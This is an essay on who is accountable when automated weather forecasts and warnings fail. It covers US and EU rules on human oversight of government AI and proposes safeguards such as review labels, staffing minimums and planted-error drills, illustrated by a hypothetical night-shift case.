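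The case has no direct force in American law, and it concerned a person's own words. But it raises an awkward question about who answers for automated forecasts, which can also reassure people. A fishing crew who see a forecast of light winds may go out when they would otherwise have stayed in port. De Bernardinis chose to reassure the public. If software fills the grid and nobody reads the forecast before it is released, the crew may be just as reassured, but it is much harder to find anyone who chose to reassure them.

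### The lone forecaster

If an automated warning failed, the forecaster on shift would be the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She thinks the operator absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation they had little practice with because of automation.

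Weather forecasters have worked in conditions that would make this likely. *Where Local Forecast Offices No Longer Monitor Weather Around-The-Clock* (Dance and Muyskens, 2025) reported that four of the Weather Service's 122 local offices could not staff a night shift, so neighbouring offices took over their forecasts and warnings until morning. If shifts last eight hours, the staffing agreement's minimum of six a day would give a pair of offices an average of two people on duty at a time. Nebraska's state climatologist, Deb Bathke, said in a report carried by the Kiowa County Press that thinly staffed offices might be unable to watch radar properly or issue timely warnings during severe weather.

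Suppose one forecaster is covering two areas overnight. Storms cross the first area from one until four in the morning, and the forecaster spends those hours issuing warnings. Meanwhile, the Blend's wind forecast for a lake in the second area, which is 15 knots too low, goes out unedited, and a boat capsizes after sunrise. An inquiry would find that the forecaster had the right to correct the grid and did not. The forecaster had almost no chance to prevent the accident, but would look negligent on paper. The people who made the Blend the default, left the posts vacant and combined the two areas were not on duty that night, but they had more control over the outcome than the forecaster.

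Elish's argument fits this case well, but it would fit much less well if the forecaster had seen clear rotation on radar and failed to issue a tornado warning, because forecasters decide for themselves whether to issue those warnings. Investigators would need to know how many storms the forecaster was handling, when the bad grid appeared, and whether anyone had arranged for help.

The forecaster would be unlikely to pay damages, because since 1988 US law has generally made the government, not the employee, the defendant in lawsuits over negligence at work. The forecaster could still face discipline and public blame. St. Louis, for example, put its emergency management commissioner on leave after the sirens failed. She had more control than Elish's operators because she could have given a clear order. But she did not design the confusing procedure alone, and she did not break the Fire Department's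 button.

Elish's examples show that this pattern occurs, but they don't establish how often. Sometimes operators are at fault, and sometimes blame goes elsewhere. There was no operator to blame for the false earthquake alert of December 2025, and politicians instead questioned the system's safeguards and federal staff cuts. One alert is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agency could be less accountable with a reviewer who has no time to review than with no reviewer.

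## Rules that could keep a person accountable

Rules on government use of AI usually require human oversight, but few make an agency show that the overseer can do the job. A forecaster with no time to review may therefore be enough to satisfy them. It is also hard to tell whether the rules apply to weather forecasts at all.

### The American rule on high-impact AI

Since April 2025, US federal agencies have worked under a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, among other things, people's health or public safety. Agencies must also presume that certain uses are high-impact,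 including the safety-critical functions of emergency services.

Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named person signs it to accept the risk. The agency then has to monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from the public. An agency that cannot meet these requirements has to stop using the AI or get a waiver. Its chief AI officer can grant a waiver after finding in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

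In a footnote that fits earthquake alerts well, Vought accepts that it would be impractical for a person to approve each action when a safety system has to act at once. The agency still has to decide how people will oversee the system.

Weather forecasts are harder to classify. MeriTalk reports that NOAA introduced its AI models in December 2025 to give forecasters faster and more accurate guidance. If a forecaster weighs that guidance against radar and other models, NOAA can plausibly argue that no single model is a principal basis for the forecast. But if a short-staffed office uses load-and-go, the software's output is the only basis. Whether the rule covers the software could therefore depend on how an office uses it that day, which an agency would miss if it classified software by its intended use.

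There is a similar gap for translated warnings. Agencies must presume that AI translation is high-impact if the result is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision. A translated tornado warning informs a family's decision, so the presumption does not seem to apply, although the translation could still meet the general definition of high-impact AI.

NOAA belongs to the Department of Commerce, which had not yet issued its own definition of high-impact AI when Epley (2025) wrote *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*. The department's chief information officer must approve every AI system before anyone uses it, and the department can shut down a system that breaks its policy. This puts a named person in charge, but Brian Epley was both chief information officer and chief AI officer, so he approved systems, chaired the council that advised on them, and could waive the safeguards.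 He was also responsible for AI at bodies as different as the Census Bureau and the patent office, and could hardly be expected to know how well the National Blend forecasts wind over a particular lake. Vought's memorandum asks agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose people who answer for the results. At the Weather Service, that would probably mean someone who runs forecasting.

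Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilds the 2025 inventory from the government's file and counts 3,611 systems, of which 445 are high-impact. Its table of agencies with high-impact systems accounts for 443 of these and does not include Commerce, so the department reported two at most. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215, including software that summarises clinical data (Government Executive, 2026). It is hard to see why a summary that a clinician will presumably read should be high-impact when a model whose output a tornado forecaster will read is not. NOAA's AI models went into operation just as agencies were finishing these inventories, so the next one should be more informative. Commerce has renamed its inventory page the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, following a presidential order of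 29 September 2026.

The phrase "principal basis" has caused trouble at other agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies cited the "principal basis" test, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". FedScoop explains that uses ruled out this way no longer have to meet the same standards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but for the Weather Service the answer would soon be yes for nearly every forecast, and the agency would need lighter safeguards for forecasting tomorrow's temperature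 than for forecasting a hurricane.

The public learns little from a high-impact label. Agencies left the human fail-safe entry blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact systems and reported an established fail-safe for 37. AI Analytics rightly warns against reading a blank as a "no", because an agency may have a fail-safe and not have reported it.

### European law and the World Meteorological Organization

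Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A forecaster watching five storms while software refills the wind grid could reasonably argue that they lacked the necessary support.

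However, public weather warnings probably do not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls or decides which ones ambulances and fire crews should answer first. It also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Neither entry mentions forecasts or public warnings. A lawyer might argue that warning software qualifies if it directly sets rescue crews' priorities, but an ordinary flood warning seems to fall outside the list. The European Commission can propose additions to the list.

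These duties do not apply yet, even for uses on the list. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, has long promoted the principle that each country should have a single official voice for weather warnings, usually its national weather service. This protects people from conflicting messages in an emergency. The principle only concerns which organisation issues a warning, so a national service could follow it while publishing every warning automatically.

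### Green's objection to required oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot do the required overseeing, and that relying on it makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. The agency and its supplier then benefit from the software, while front-line staff are blamed for its errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar doubt about the White House's recent AI policy framework and new state legislation, which also rely on human review.

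Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green suggests considering both how much a decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A temperature forecast for Friday needs little discretion, and software does it well, so an agency could reasonably automate it and disclose that it has. Deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs more discretion because it involves weighing lives against disruption, which even an accurate forecast of the storm's track does not settle.

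The objection is strong for a national desk where one person approves 1.3 million grid squares. It is weaker for forecasts of hurricane strength and extreme heat, where forecasters have scored better than the guidance. Much of the debate about government algorithms concerns courts, policing and welfare, where nobody may ever learn whether a decision was right. Weather agencies learn within days whether a forecast was right, so they could produce the evidence Green wants far more easily than a court could.

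His proposal can also delay useful automation. If an agency must prove that automation is justified before adopting it, the existing practice continues until someone has the proof. That is fine when the existing practice works, but it would be harmful if automatic tornado warnings could already save lives and the agency spent four years demonstrating it. Getting public approval for every software upgrade would also be slow, so it would make more sense to seek approval for a kind of product, such as unreviewed wind forecasts for days 4 to 7, and to reopen the question when the results or conditions change. The Weather Service consulted the public for months about version 5.0 of the Blend. Under Green's approach, it would also have had to ask whether the Blend should be the forecast.

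### Nine rules compared

An agency that accepted Green's argument would still need specific rules. Most of the precedents below are partial, and some come from outside weather forecasting.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named official approves each class of automated product | Guidance becomes the forecast without anyone deciding that it should | Changes take longer | US Department of Commerce approval of AI systems |
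| The agency sets accuracy tests before the switch | Managers choose favourable scores afterwards | Months of producing forecasts both ways | Australian comparisons of automated and official forecasts |
| Labels show whether a person reviewed a forecast | The public cannot tell review from neglect | People may ignore good automatic forecasts | "AUTO" in airport weather reports |
| The agency openly reduces a service below a minimum staffing level | Overloaded forecasters approve without looking | People lose a useful product | US flight cuts in November 2025 |
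| A rule settles whether to publish when nobody responds | An alarm waits while the storm approaches | More false alarms or more missed warnings | Earthquake alerts, which never wait |
| Software logs overrides | Nobody can tell whether review helps | Forecasters may feel watched | Experimental forecasts at NOAA's testbed |
| Managers plant errors in drills | The agency overestimates its reviewers | Staff time | Airport baggage screening |
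| Set failures automatically return the product to human issue | Faulty software keeps publishing | The agency must keep enough skilled forecasters | No close precedent in public forecasting |
| Independent investigators review disasters | The agency investigates itself | Money, and months of waiting | US transport accident investigations |

### Approval and testing before the switch

An approval should cover a narrow class of product and state its conditions. For example, an official could sensibly approve unreviewed temperature forecasts for days 4 to 7, with an expiry date, but "AI forecasts" would be too broad a class. The approval should also lapse when the product's use changes. Vought counts a change in the conditions of use as a possible "significant modification" even if the code stays the same. By that standard, allowing short-staffed offices to leave the Blend unedited could have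 required a new assessment, because it changed how much checking the forecast received.

People can approve even urgent messages in advance. The Weather Service sends Spanish alerts to phones using fixed templates, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The agency chose templates over AI translation because phone carriers do not support every character, and developed them with the federal emergency management and communications agencies. Templates also let people check the wording long before a storm, though they can't describe anything their writers did not foresee.

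The Australian Bureau comes closest to testing before automation. Loveday and colleagues describe its "Evidence Targeted Automation" displays, which compare the accuracy of fully automated and official forecasts, and their economic value to users, over several months. Each graph comes with an explanation for managers who are not experts in scoring forecasts. The Bureau has used the results to decide what to automate, but the article does not mention a pass mark fixed in advance, so managers could still disagree about how good the automated forecasts need to be.

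A pass mark might require automatic wind forecasts to catch almost as many gales as those edited by forecasters. Checking this takes a lot of data when the weather is rare. Suppose forecasters catch 80% of gales and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 75%. If it tested the two methods on separate gales, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,100 gales for each. Scoring both methods on the same gales would usually take fewer, but a single office might still need many years to record enough. The agency would have to pool results from across the country, which could hide a local weakness.

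The translation project lacked such a standard. The Government Accountability Office told the Weather Service to set performance goals for its AI translations and identify the resources they need, Smart Cities Dive reports. According to Nextgov, the agency had no long-term plan because it was unsure how the project would fit into its other work. Without a decision on how accurate a translated warning must be, nobody can say when the errors are bad enough to stop the translations.

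### Labels that people can trust

For decades, routine airport weather reports have carried the word "AUTO" when instruments produced them without human intervention. The US Geological Survey similarly marks earthquakes in its online catalogue as "automatic" or "reviewed". Pilots and seismologists know what these one-word labels mean.

A town forecast could be labeled "reviewed at 4:10 am" or "automatic, not reviewed". The software should apply the first label only if a forecaster opened the relevant part of the grid, because forecasters would soon press a "reviewed" button without checking. A forecaster could still open the grid without thinking about it, but a forecast that nobody looked at would not be labeled as reviewed.

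European law already links AI labels to human review, though for a different purpose. Article 50 of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule could plausibly cover a written forecast drafted by AI, but not a grid of temperatures, because a grid is not a text.

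Some people might ignore an accurate forecast because it is labeled "automatic", since the Met Office's survey found much less confidence in AI forecasts. In a tornado warning, the instruction to take shelter matters more than how the agency produced the warning, so the agency could leave the label off the phone alert and put it in the public record.

### Too few forecasters, or no answer

With load-and-go, the public can hardly tell that an agency is short of staff. A minimum staffing rule would reveal the shortage, because the agency would have to announce which service it was suspending. In November 2025, during a government shutdown, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports because too few air traffic controllers were available. Passengers were angry, but they knew that flights had been cut and why.

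The Weather Service's staffing agreement already set a minimum number of shifts for paired offices. In April 2025, EISWG, a working group that advises NOAA, said staff cuts "must fully account for their immediate and long-term impact" on services and safety. A better minimum would vary with the expected weather. Karstens and colleagues think one forecaster can maintain about five tornado warnings by hand. An office expecting up to ten at once would need at least two people on warnings, plus someone for the phones and the routine forecast. Forecasts of storm numbers are often wrong, so the office would also need people it could call in.

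Managers might set the minimum at whatever they can already staff. To guard against this, the people who set it should publish their reasoning, and an outside body could compare that reasoning with the logs from busy nights.

Even a well-staffed office can miss an alarm. Suppose that software flags a possible tornado and the forecaster does not respond within two minutes. The alarm could go to a neighbouring office first, but eventually someone has to have decided whether silence means "publish" or "withhold". The cost-loss rule can guide that decision. If sheltering costs 1 unit, a timely warning prevents a loss of 20, and a false alarm costs another 3 in lost trust, the software should publish when the chance of a tornado is above

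(1 + 3) / (20 + 3) = 17%

An agency has to choose how often an alarm must have proved right before it goes out, because withholding a warning also has consequences. In a hypothetical case, an alarm that has been right 30% of the time should go out, but not one that has been right 1% of the time. A compromise is to let the software issue a milder message. The software in the 2016 testbed system could assign an advisory but not a warning.

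When an agency withholds new guidance for a routine forecast, an older forecast usually stays in place. The new guidance is probably better, so the agency should normally publish it with a label. The exception is a forecast that people rely on to avoid danger and that the guidance often gets wrong, such as wind over a lake.

Busy forecasters are also tempted to let a timer run out. If half of an office's warnings go out that way, the office has automated those warnings without anyone approving the change, so managers need to see how many warnings are sent by the timer.

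### Checking the checkers

Green also favours tracking how often people override algorithms. The logs would cost little to store, and the software already has most of the data. The bigger problem is that forecasters may feel watched and start making small edits to look busy. The Northern Territory's temperature forecasts show that unnecessary edits can do real damage. An agency should therefore never set a target for overrides. It could publish totals for each office and keep individual records for training and investigations.

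Airport screening machines can insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and managers see how many the screeners catch. Forecasting agencies could test their reviewers in a similar way by planting errors in forecasts. An agency that claims its reviewers stop dangerous errors would then have to report how many they stopped, which is the evidence Green wants. If they caught one in five, the agency could improve the reviewers' job or admit that the product is nearly automatic.

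A rule that automatically returns forecasting to human issue needs an error limit agreed beforehand. Suppose an office publishes 200 automatic forecasts a month and its approved rate of serious errors is 0.5%, or one a month on average. If the errors were independent, four or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. If the true rate rose to 2.5%, four or more would occur in about 74% of months. Stopping automatic issue after four serious errors in a month would therefore catch most large failures within a month or two, with few false stops. Stopping after two would be faster, but it would halt software that still met the approved rate in about one month in four.

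One storm can spoil twenty forecasts, so the agency should count the weather events that had bad forecasts instead of counting each bad forecast. It should make an exception for any fault so dangerous that one occurrence is enough to act on.

US agencies already have weaker versions of this rule. Vought requires a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, and Epley says that Commerce will immediately pause AI that may break its rules. In both cases, an official has to decide that something has gone wrong. A limit fixed in advance would stop the software without a manager having to admit that an earlier decision was a mistake. But the agency needs forecasters who can take over, and if a short-staffed office has none, it should suspend the product.

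After a disaster, investigators should be independent of whoever approved the software. The Weather Service sends teams to review its own performance after some major events and publishes their findings. These expert reviews are valuable, but an agency may find it easier to criticise a forecaster's decision than its own staffing policy. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aircraft accidents, is separate from the agency that regulates airlines. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which may make witnesses more candid. A similar body for weather disasters would need the original forecasts, logs and staffing records, so agencies have to keep them routinely because they can't know in advance which ones an investigation will need.

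### One forecaster on a night shift

In a hypothetical example, the agency's director of forecasting signs an automation rule in March for the office at Port Alder, beside a large lake. Temperature forecasts for days 2 to 7 may go out unreviewed if they are labelled, but a forecaster must review the next day's lake wind forecast. A tornado warning normally needs a forecaster's approval. If nobody answers the software's alarm within two minutes, it goes to the neighbouring office at Harlow. If nobody there answers within two more minutes, the software issues the warning itself, provided that similar alarms have been right at least 30% of the time in tests. The Port Alder office must have two forecasters on duty whenever storms are likely.

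One evening in June, storms are likely and the second forecaster calls in sick. The regional duty manager cannot find a replacement. She suspends the lake wind forecast until morning, posts a notice saying so, and asks Harlow to expect alarms. She is responsible for the shift, including the decision to run it with one person.

At 1:10 am the software flags a storm, and the forecaster issues a warning within a minute. At 1:32 it flags another. He studies the radar, judges the rotation too weak, and rejects the alarm, and a tornado destroys several houses at 1:50. A third alarm sounds at 1:41, while he is on the phone with a county official. The alarm passes at 1:43 to Harlow, where a forecaster issues a warning at 1:44 for a tornado that arrives at 1:52.

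The Port Alder forecaster is responsible for rejecting the second alarm, but that doesn't make him negligent. According to the log, he examined the storm and had only one other warning in force, so investigators can ask other forecasters to judge the same radar images without telling them what happened. If most of them would also have rejected the alarm, his decision was reasonable and the agency may need better radar tools or training. If nearly all of them would have issued a warning, he is more to blame.

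Harlow's warning had eight minutes' lead time and might have had ten without the two-minute wait. The director set the rule that required the wait, so she has to defend it. She could point out that a shorter wait would send Harlow many alarms that Port Alder was about to answer. The Harlow forecaster is responsible for the warning itself.

The unpublished guidance for the lake underestimated the wind by 15 knots. A boat owner who checks at five in the morning finds the notice and has to decide without a forecast, which is inconvenient but safer than relying on a forecast of light winds. On most nights the guidance would have been good, and the manager would also be responsible for withholding a useful forecast from boaters.

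Responsibility would shift if the facts were different. If the manager had left the lake forecast running to avoid complaints, she would be more responsible than the forecaster for the capsized boat. If the director had approved the 30% threshold without any tests, she would be responsible for a false warning that the software issued. If the region had no money for relief staff, the manager could not have met the staffing minimum on any night when someone was ill, and the inquiry should examine the people who set that minimum without funding it.
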